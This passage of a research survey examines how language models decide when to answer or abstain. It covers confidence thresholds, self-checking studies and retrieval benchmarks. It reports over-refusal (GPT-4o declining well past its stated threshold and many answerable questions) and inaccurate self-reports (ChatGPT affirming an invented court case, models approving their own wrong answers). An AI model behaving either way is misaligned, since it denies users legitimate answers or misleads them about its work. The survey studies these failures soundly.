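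GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. Its first-phase confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on the decision. But GPT-4o did not apply the threshold as written. According to the fitted rule, it was equally likely to answer or decline when

stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent and a small adjustment for difficulty left out. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a multiplier of 1 and nothing to subtract. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should decline only if the threshold is above 80%, but it already declined half the time at a threshold of 46%.

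The mismatch is clearest at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction should answer almost every question. The fitted rule implies that GPT-4o would still decline half the time when it was 60% confident, and about a quarter of the time when it was 80% confident. The prompt set no penalty for asking for advice, which may have encouraged the model to decline. The extra caution achieved little, because each 10-point rise in the threshold increased accuracy among answers by only about 1 point.

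The same prompt had little effect on Gemma. It declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced refusals every time. With that wording, Gemma's confidence predicted its refusals, as it had in the second phase. The original wording had evidently failed to make Gemma use its confidence when deciding whether to decline. Prompts that state penalties have the same problem when models ignore those penalties.

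The four models differed considerably in how they applied the rule:

| Model | Confidence at which it declined half the time, cautious prompt | Stated threshold at which it declined half the time when 80% confident | AUROC, measured confidence | AUROC, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 46% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 76% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 80B | 68% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
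| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 54% | 0.63 | 0.53 |

DeepSeek came closest to the stated rule, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than GPT-4o's.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stating a threshold mainly changes the model's rule for when to refuse and leaves its confidence largely intact. Their evidence is that confidence measured in the first phase, before the model saw any threshold, still predicted refusals at every threshold. This shows that the original estimate survived to some extent, but a measurement taken before the instruction can't show whether the instruction changed the estimate. It may have done so somewhat, and nothing here suggests that it made the estimate more accurate.

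The multiple-choice format also makes it hard to extend these results to ordinary questions. The researchers found no usable trace of Gemma's later confidence in its activity at the end of each question; the signal appeared only after the model had processed the options. An open question has no options, so the model has to produce its own candidate answer, and its confidence may form differently. All four phases also used the same question set and required an immediate answer. Models that reason at length first could catch some of their mistakes.

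### Errors made with high certainty

A model that made better use of its confidence would still make the errors it is confident about. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

Simhi and colleagues first selected questions that a model answered correctly every time over repeated attempts. They then asked the same questions in two different settings. In one, the user wrote like a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, two students were preparing for a test, and the prompt contained a few spelling mistakes. The model sometimes answered incorrectly in these settings. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word of the answer, the gap between the two most probable first words, and how much the meaning of its answers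 varied over repeated attempts.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. When Mistral 7B, a small open model, was tested in the child setting, about 20% of the errors by the version that only continues text had a certainty of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9. Certainty was no lower in Gemma 2 27B than in the 9-billion-parameter version.

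Raising the threshold would be costly, because many right answers already had low certainty even though the model knew the fact.

The 10% to 40% range applies only to errors on facts the model knew, and it doesn't measure how common such errors are overall. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the model is certain of a falsehood because it never learned the truth, like Claude's citation for Karpathy. The student setting is also a somewhat unfair test. The model plays Bob, the weaker of the two students, and the prompt says that guessing is better than not answering, so some wrong answers could be in character. The child setting doesn't have this problem. All the models were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may have changed a great deal.

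Confident errors do the most damage where caution is most important. For a threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). Suppose a model faces every threshold from 0 to 1 equally often and answers whenever its confidence is high enough. An error made with confidence c then costs, on average,

−ln(1 − c) − c.

An error at 60% confidence loses about 0.3 points, and one at 99% loses about 3.6. A right answer at 99% earns just under 1 point, so it takes nearly four right answers at that confidence to make up for one error. *BAS* proposes a measure of this general type, which scores confidence by the gains and losses from answering or declining across a range of thresholds. AUROC doesn't capture this penalty because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers.

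In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues gave models medical multiple-choice questions with an explicit option to abstain. Even highly accurate models often failed to choose it when they were uncertain. This failure differs from a confident error because the models answered despite being uncertain.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the same high-certainty errors recurred in both of their settings. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, 27% of those found in either setting appeared in both, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Asking again in different words would therefore expose many confident errors but miss some that persist across prompts. A model is also likely to approve these persistent errors when asked to check its own answer.

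## A model asked to check its own answer

A developer who doubts a model's answers can ask it to check each one and withhold those that fail. A well-known example of such a check going wrong comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York. One of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

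Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when this exchange took place, so the reply may not have influenced what the lawyers filed. Other checks exposed the error. Neither Schwartz nor Avianca's lawyers could find the full decision, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. Castel ordered the two lawyers responsible and their firm to pay $5,000.

The searches used records that existed independently of ChatGPT, while ChatGPT's reply came from the same model that had invented the case. But one exchange with an early chatbot can't show how often self-checks fail, or whether a model is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes.

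### Six models check medical answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both using questions about medical images, such as X-rays and tissue slides. It tested six open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Three of them had special training in medicine. All six have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

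Each model first answered a question about an image. In a new conversation, the same model received the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the reference answer, and judged whether the proposed answer was correct.

On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. Across five sets of questions, the rate ranged from 46% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The paper's accuracy scores imply that the models also approved about 81% of their right answers, so the check barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, withholding every answer that failed the check would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from 50% to about 47%.

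Some of these approvals hardly involved judging the answer. Jin and colleagues asked Phi-4 to check a competing answer to the same question for each of 255 answers it had approved. It approved both answers in 187 cases. Where one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it approved both in 63 of 68 cases.

Models also find it particularly hard to check their own answers about medical images. Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, and the share of wrong answers that the models approved was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones.

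### Their own errors and other models' errors

A lenient checker approves many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them. To separate leniency from shared errors, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, without saying which model had written each one. They then fitted the 122,364 judgements with a statistical model that allowed for some checkers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing.

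All six models were more likely to approve a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of approval (the chance of approving divided by the chance of not approving) ranged from 2.32 times as high for Lingshu to 8.53 times as high for MedGemma. If a checker approves 50% of other models' errors, it would approve about 70% of comparable errors of its own at Lingshu's ratio and about 90% at MedGemma's.

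This comparison is complicated because a model judging its own error always faces a question it got wrong, but it may know the answer to a question that another model got wrong. The statistical model partly accounts for this by letting each question be harder for some checkers than for others. A gap in knowledge that affects both the answer and the check is itself one way a shared error can arise.

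The models might also just prefer their own style. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they favoured their own answers in both groups, by an average of 10.5 percentage points for right answers and 17.6 points for wrong ones. The extra preference for wrong answers came mostly from Gemma 4 and would be about 3 points without that model, so this is weak evidence that the effect is specific to errors. But a model would also favour its own right answers if it tends both to give and to approve whatever looks right to it, true or not.

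*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found, across 12 models from four families, that a checker accepted more wrong solutions the more similar it was to the model that had produced them. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker from another family. A second model from a different developer may therefore provide a more independent check, though it could still share some of the same mistakes.

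There is less evidence from larger models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three commercial models to check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled almost everything as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, which looks like the same effect. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been more convincing. Jin and colleagues' design can distinguish these explanations because every model judges every other model's errors.

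### Hiding the answer and changing the image

If seeing a proposed answer biases the checker, hiding that answer and having the model solve the question again might help. Jin and colleagues tried this on questions the models had answered wrongly. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it, and only 8.3% of the new answers were right.

Agreement between two attempts by the same model is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Jin and colleagues tested a check that approved an answer if a fresh attempt matched it. With this check, the models approved between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the question set. The plain self-check did better on all five sets.

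The checkers may also have relied too little on the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same set and repeated the check. The models still approved 66.4% of the wrong answers they had approved before, and 70.4% of the right ones. (An appendix gives 74.3% and 79.6%, with a similar gap.) The verdicts depended on the image to some extent, but changing it removed approvals of right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. A similar image may often show the same condition, so this test can't establish much by itself.

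Attempts to get the models to make better use of the correct image also did little. Two existing methods that strengthen the image's influence reduced the approval rate for wrong answers to between 58% and 68%. But the models also rejected more right answers, and they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a small set of questions, marking the relevant part of the image or cropping to it didn't reliably help either.

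### Five rounds of correction

Developers sometimes feed the result of a check back to the model to improve its answer. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of this, passing the checker's verdict and explanation into each new attempt. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Across the five sets of questions, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong ended up still wrong but approved by the checker, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

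The checks are probably not the only reason accuracy fell. The published prompt for a new attempt calls for "a corrected answer" even if the previous answer passed the check, so it may have encouraged the models to change answers that were already right. But the prompt can't explain why the checker approved so many wrong answers. A false approval does more damage in such a loop than in a single check, because the model reads it before answering again.

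### One small visual test

Jin and colleagues' repair, called MirageCheck, replaces the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow question about the image. It applies only to answers that have already passed the plain self-check. As an invented example, suppose the model has said that a mass is in the left lung:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If it now says the right lung, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question: "Which side of the chest contains the mass?"
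2. In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question. It records what it observes.
3. In another conversation, the model sees that record and the two answers in random order, without the image. It chooses the answer that the record supports. The original answer keeps its approval only if the model chooses it.

The rival answer determines what the model looks for but doesn't count as a vote. The model makes the observation without seeing either answer, so neither answer can bias the observation.

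The repair reduced the share of wrong answers the model approved from 71.0% to roughly 40% or 45% on average, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The table below shows the trade-off on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about images from medical papers. The last column is calculated for a batch in which half the answers are right.

| Check | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Error rate among answers |
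|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Plain self-check | 85% | 72% | 46% |
| Self-check, then reject if a fresh attempt disagrees | 81% | 65% | 44% |
| Self-check, then the visual test | 69% | 40% | 37% |

The visual test rejected 44% of the wrong answers that had passed the plain check and 19% of the right ones, so it did target wrong answers. But it also raised the share of all right answers rejected from 15% to 31%, and more than a third of the answers that passed both checks would still be wrong.

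The repair also needed about nine calls to the model per question. The extra calls don't explain the improvement, because in a separate comparison, a majority vote over nine plain self-checks approved 76% of wrong answers, while the repair approved 56%.

In the five-round loop, the repair prevented the decline by keeping accuracy at 41.27%, almost exactly where it started, but it produced too few corrections to be useful. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, it mostly made the models stricter and did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

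A narrow question can help only if the model can answer it and use the result. Jin and colleagues tested whether models could use the result by giving five of the models the one fact that settled a question. For example, they supplied the horizontal position of a marked region when the question was whether it lay to the left or right. The models gave a correct verdict in 57% of attempts, compared with 48% without the fact. Small models like these may fail as checkers even when given decisive evidence.

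### Where self-checking helps

In other experiments, self-checks were useful but not close to reliable. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, the model from the steering experiment. Gemma gave a short answer without reasoning, judged whether that answer was correct, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, improved from 58.5% to 63.2% on a similar test.

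Gemma approved 68% of its wrong answers, almost as high a share as the medical models did, but unlike them it also approved 98% of its right answers. If it declined to answer whenever it rejected its own answer, it would withhold about 78 wrong answers and only 15 right ones per 1,000 questions, and the error rate among the answers it gave would fall from 24.5% to about 18%. Gemma's rejections were therefore worth acting on, and they were much better targeted at wrong answers than GPT-4o's refusals under the cautious prompt.

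Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. A person can fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Similarly, a model that has finished its answer can assess the whole answer against the question, which is a different computation from producing it. In both models, internal activity just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it, predicted the verdict.

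When asked what it believed the answer was, Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved, and about a third of those changes were right. Its yes-or-no verdicts therefore didn't reflect some of the information it could use to answer, although it kept most of the wrong answers it had approved.

The same experiments also support Jin and colleagues' finding about a model's own errors. On a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, 11% of obviously wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Part of this gap arises because Gemma could correctly answer most of the questions paired with the other wrong answers, but had failed every question behind its own errors.

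Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether a self-check helps a model choose which questions to decline. The test used five small open models and only multiple-choice questions. The self-check score was the probability each model assigned to "True" when asked about its own answer, as in Terven and colleagues' baseline.

The result depended strongly on the questions and the model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scoring Qwen-7B's answers by the average probability of their words gave an AUROC of 0.555, and the self-check raised it to 0.886. If the developer could tolerate errors in 10% of the answers given, coverage rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model of similar size, the self-check lowered the AUROC from 0.614 to 0.494,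 no better than chance.

The total probability of the answer, which needs no second call to the model, often did as well as the self-check. For Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, it had an AUROC of 0.742 and allowed 11.8% coverage at a 10% error rate, against 0.3% for the self-check. The comparison isn't exact, because the total probability can also select a different answer. On ARC-Challenge, the self-check still did better at that error rate, with 46.3% coverage against 33.4%.

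Phalod suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that a model may detect shaky reasoning in its own answer but miss a falsehood that seems natural to it. Someone who believes a common misconception will probably accept it again on a second look, and so may a model trained on text that repeats it.

A model with tools can also gather new evidence when it checks its own answer. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out computing tasks by typing commands and reading the results. They recreated each agent's first complete solution, scored it, and compared the score with the agent's own check. The table shows their results beside the others.

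| Setting | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images, six models | 81% | 71% |
| Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | 98% | 68% |
| Trivia, Qwen 2.5 7B | 95% | 50% |
| Computing tasks, ten agents with tools | 90% | 38% |

The medical and trivia results more likely differ because of what the check requires than because of model size alone, since Qwen 2.5 7B is about as small as the medical models. A model that has stored a fact can compare it with a finished answer, but a model that misread an image has to read the same image again with the same limited skill. The medical models also started from a much lower accuracy, so they often lacked the knowledge needed to check an answer.

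The agents had the advantage of seeing what happened when they ran their solutions. When their checks reported an error, there was one 93% of the time, and their final solutions were right 25.4 percentage points more often than their first ones. But they repaired only 49% of the errors they detected, and only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were right. The agents also chose what to test, and an agent that has misread a task may well write a test that its wrong solution passes. Documents supplied with a question also provide outside evidence, but the model still has to judge whether they contain the answer.

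## Told to answer only from the documents supplied

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer using facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since it was trained.

Systems that supply documents usually instruct the model with something like "Answer from these passages only. If the answer isn't there, say so." The model then has to judge whether the passages contain the answer, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. This should be easier, because the model can reread the text. But search programs pick passages that resemble the question, and even a close match may not answer it.

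Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Twin Worlds*. A model is asked which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage it is given says that Bale retired in January 2023 after spending much of his career as a winger, but doesn't mention his position in the last season. Because it names a position in a sentence about his retirement, the passage looks as if it contains the answer. A model could faithfully follow the instruction to answer only from the documents and still reply "winger", which is wrong or at least unsupported. All five separate attempts produced that answer, and the passage narrowly passed a separate check for sufficient evidence.

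### What counts as sufficient evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The supported answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. However, a passage that clearly states a false answer also counts as sufficient.

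The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so they used it to label three larger question sets. In one set, Musique, where each question requires combining several facts, 55.4% came with insufficient passages.

The table shows how four models from 2024 handled the 115 hand-labelled cases.

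| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All four models declined far more often when the passages were insufficient, so they had some ability to recognize this. But Gemini still answered half of those questions, and about 81% of these answers were wrong, compared with 15% when the passages were sufficient. Only 52 cases had insufficient passages, so small differences between models mean little. On the larger sets, the models often gave more wrong answers than refusals when the evidence was insufficient.

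### Whether passages make a model more willing to answer

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when given passages to answer from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence, whether or not the text contains the answer.

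Part of this fall is desirable, because many of the passages did contain the answer. Gemini's 100% appears to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so declining to answer them without documents is reasonable. Mistral 7B's results on Musique are a clearer sign of trouble. Passages reduced its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% and raised its right answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%.

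More recent work found the opposite effect. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to Minecraft after the date of the documents supplied. Some models could run with reasoning on or off, which made 40 configurations. In 38 of them, a single search made the model more likely to admit that it lacked the answer. For instance, when asked how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides, Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8 (the right answer is 4) without documents, but declined to answer with them. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research assistant and found that adding a fixed set of passages raised one Qwen model's abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9% and another's from 4.0% to 49.8%. The extra caution was harmful there, because both models scored worse than they had without passages.

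The difference probably comes from what the passages contain. The Minecraft pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so it is easy to notice that copper is missing. The Bale passage contains a word that would fit as an answer. Thakur and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Each of their questions began with a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains, which brought in familiar but unhelpful passages. Removing the scenario made all ten models they tested more likely to decline correctly.

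In another test, the models could judge whether their passages were sufficient and request up to two more searches if not. Correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra searches probably gave the models more related text from which to build unsupported answers.

### Right answers without sufficient passages

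One objection is that a model may know the answer even when the documents don't contain it. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the passages in the larger sets were insufficient. Some correct answers came from training, some from combining a fragment of the passages with something the model already knew, and some from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The models still answered some questions correctly after the researchers removed those that could be answered with no passages.

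A rule to decline whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many right answers. Models already lose some right answers this way. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when every retrieved document was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

Whether a correct answer from memory counts as a failure depends on the developer's instructions. If the prompt lets the model use both the passages and its own knowledge, the answer is a success, and refusing would have been a mistake. Thakur and colleagues use this standard, so they expect a refusal only when neither source supports an answer.

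If a model is told to use only the supplied passages, an answer from memory is a failure even when it is true. Developers usually give this instruction because readers need to trace each answer to a document, or because the documents are more current than the model. Suppose a company changed its refund period last month and the search program missed the new policy. A model that recalls the old period will answer some questions correctly and others wrongly, and the customer can't tell which answers are correct.

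A lucky guess is a failure of self-assessment under either standard, because the model would have answered just as readily if the guess had been wrong. In the table above, 60% of the answers GPT-4o gave from insufficient passages were correct, the highest rate of the four models. By the threshold formula, those answers are worth giving only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

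An answer can also match the reference for a bad reason. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims with only passages written for other claims. Their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, and 63% to 81% of those verdicts matched the reference. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about a different story mentioned a prank website called React 365. A small Qwen model quoted this as proof that the claim was false, and the same model, acting as an independent auditor, accepted it as proof. A larger Qwen model in that role rejected the quotation.

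### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Since neither the passages nor the model's confidence settles whether to answer, Joren and colleagues combined the two:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability that its answer is right. Open models did this by producing 20 answers and checking them repeatedly, and commercial models by stating a probability.
2. A separate model, FLAMe, reads the question and the passages and labels them sufficient or insufficient. It doesn't see the answer.
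3. A simple statistical model, fitted to past examples, combines the probability and the label into one score that predicts whether the answer is wrong.
4. The developer chooses a cutoff, and the system withholds answers whose score is too poor.

Unlike standard calibration, combining the model's confidence with whether the passages are sufficient can change how answers are ranked, and so better separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one answer with insufficient passages and 65% confident in another with sufficient ones. A cutoff on confidence alone would withhold the better-supported answer first, but the combined score can reverse the order.

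On HotpotQA, another set of questions that often need several facts, the combined score raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% at the strictest cutoffs. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. The combined score did not improve Gemma's accuracy on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and the fitted statistical model gave the sufficiency label no weight.

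The researchers also tried to make Mistral 7B more cautious by fine-tuning it on 2,000 Musique questions. For 400 questions whose passages were insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The trained model declined only 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8% before training, and gave more wrong answers. Using a separate step outside the model to decide whether to answer worked better here and also let the developer adjust the cutoff.

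### Passages with deliberate defects

Evidence can also be defective in ways other than missing the answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models had handled correctly and altered the questions or passages to introduce a defect. They used 176 kinds of alteration, grouped into six types:

- an ambiguity that allows several readings
- a contradiction between facts
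- a missing fact
- a false premise in the question
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income
- a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle

Each type of defect came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, so refusing would be a mistake, while the two stronger levels made refusal the only correct response. A panel of AI models had to approve every case unanimously. A human expert who reviewed samples accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

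More than 30 models then had to either answer or give a code naming the defect. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with single documents, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy with several documents, at 47.4%.

Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the model also gave the right code for the defect. These figures therefore combine detecting a defect with naming it, and don't mean that the models answered more than half of the defective cases. On the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it named the right defect in only 54.1% of cases. Models tended to report missing information whatever the problem was.

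Someone who just wants to avoid wrong answers needs the model to detect a defect, not to name it. Naming the defect helps when the system has to act on it, for example by searching again if a fact is missing or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question. But models also got worse at detection when given several documents, failing to refuse much more often.

GPT-4o's good detection came mostly from general caution, since it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that made more of the necessary refusals also tended to make more unnecessary ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction between sources but declined 25.9% of answerable questions on average, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a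 verdict on fewer unsupported claims than the 9-billion one (21 against 43), but it also judged fewer claims correctly when given the proper evidence (156 against 186). Models that seem to judge evidence better may largely be more willing to decline.

Refusal accuracy improved with model size for some models in *RefusalBench*, although its summary suggests that scale doesn't help. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and roughly tripled between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but it stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning raised its score by less than one percentage point. Training on preferred and rejected responses helped more, with a gain of up to 3.4 times for OLMo 2.

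When the researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence, the models gave the maximum rating to more than 73% of their responses, though only 40% to 69% were correct. The models had largely failed to recognise their mistakes, so a stricter cutoff on stated confidence would not have removed most of those mistakes.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small open models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions.

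Setiawan then took a passage that contained the answer and replaced that answer with a plausible false one. For example, a passage about who sang a song named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. With the altered passage placed among four that had no answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the right answer in only 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient made little difference.

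The altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a model that replies "Anne Archer" has arguably followed the instruction. The instruction concerns whether the passages contain an answer and doesn't require the model to doubt them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the passages only partly cover, reports results in line with Setiawan's.

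To check the passages against the model's memory, Setiawan had each model answer again without them and withheld answers that conflicted with a confident answer from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many right answers. A gentler version, which used a separate program to look for contradictions, kept more of the right answers but failed when the model's memory contained the same falsehood as the passage, which could easily happen with a popular misconception.

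### Changing the names to test the answer

Most of these methods ask a model, in one way or another, whether the evidence is sufficient. *Twin Worlds* instead tests whether the answer follows from the evidence. The method works like this:

1. Software finds the names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, in the question and passages. It replaces each one consistently with an invented name or value of the same kind, so "Gareth Bale" becomes "Elian Voss".
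2. The model answers the altered question from the altered passages.
3. The software converts any invented names in the reply back to the originals and compares the result with the model's original answer.
4. It does this with three different sets of replacements. The original answer stands only if at least two of the three results match it.

Changing the names should not affect the model's reasoning if the passages determine the answer, but a model that relied on what it remembered about Bale has nothing to remember about Elian Voss. In the Bale example, one of the three altered versions still produced "winger", but the other two led the model to reply that the text did not contain the information, so the system declined to answer.

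Using invented names affects the result. When Nguyen and colleagues used passages that didn't support the answer, GPT-5.1's altered and original answers matched 21.5% of the time with invented names and 47.5% of the time with the names of other real people and places, which presumably triggered other memorized information.

They compared the method with several others on GPT-5.1. In the table, FaithEval contains only questions the model should decline, and MIRAGE contains answerable ones.

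| Method | Declined on FaithEval | Declined on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 5.8% |
| Separate sufficiency check | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% |

The abstention prompt reduced unsupported answers, but most remained. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, it made GPT-5.1 decline too often. The model declined 84.3% of the claims, up from 32.1%, and its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 40.0%.

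Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable cases in which the model kept repeating the same answer and the sufficiency check approved the passages. Twin Worlds declined 71% of them, compared with 11% for the sufficiency check and 9% for a check of whether repeated answers agreed. Those two methods were bound to do badly because the researchers chose cases where they had failed. The abstention prompt, which was not used to select the cases, declined only 18%.

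The method needs three extra answers per question, and it suits questions built around names better than those about calculations or procedures. It would probably also accept answers based on Setiawan's altered passages, because if a text clearly names Anne Archer as the singer, a model that reads it faithfully will answer with whatever name replaces hers.

### An earlier answer in the conversation

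In an ordinary chat, the prompt may contain an earlier answer as well as a question and some passages, and models are prone to accept their own errors when those errors reappear in the prompt. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how an earlier answer affects abstention. They collected wrong answers that four open models had given without evidence, and placed each one in a new conversation with the model that had produced it. The prompt allowed the model to say that it could not determine the answer.

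Sometimes the error appeared as the assistant's own statement, "The answer is X." Sometimes the user insisted on it: "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it." The table shows how each wording changed the abstention rate, in percentage points, when the passages were on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one.

| Model | Assistant states the error | User insists on the error |
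|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The passages were the same in every column, so a self-assessment based only on whether they were sufficient would not have changed. Gemma declined 383 of the questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. After the assistant confidently stated a wrong answer, Gemma still declined 190 of those questions, but it adopted that answer in 160 and gave a different wrong answer in 31.

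The increases are harder to interpret because the user's message differs from the assistant's in both speaker and wording, and it asks for confirmation. Replying "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining, so Pagadala and colleagues caution that the increases may reflect the request for confirmation as much as pressure from the user. Nemotron hardly ever declined under any wording, so its figures are of little use for assessing how it judges evidence.

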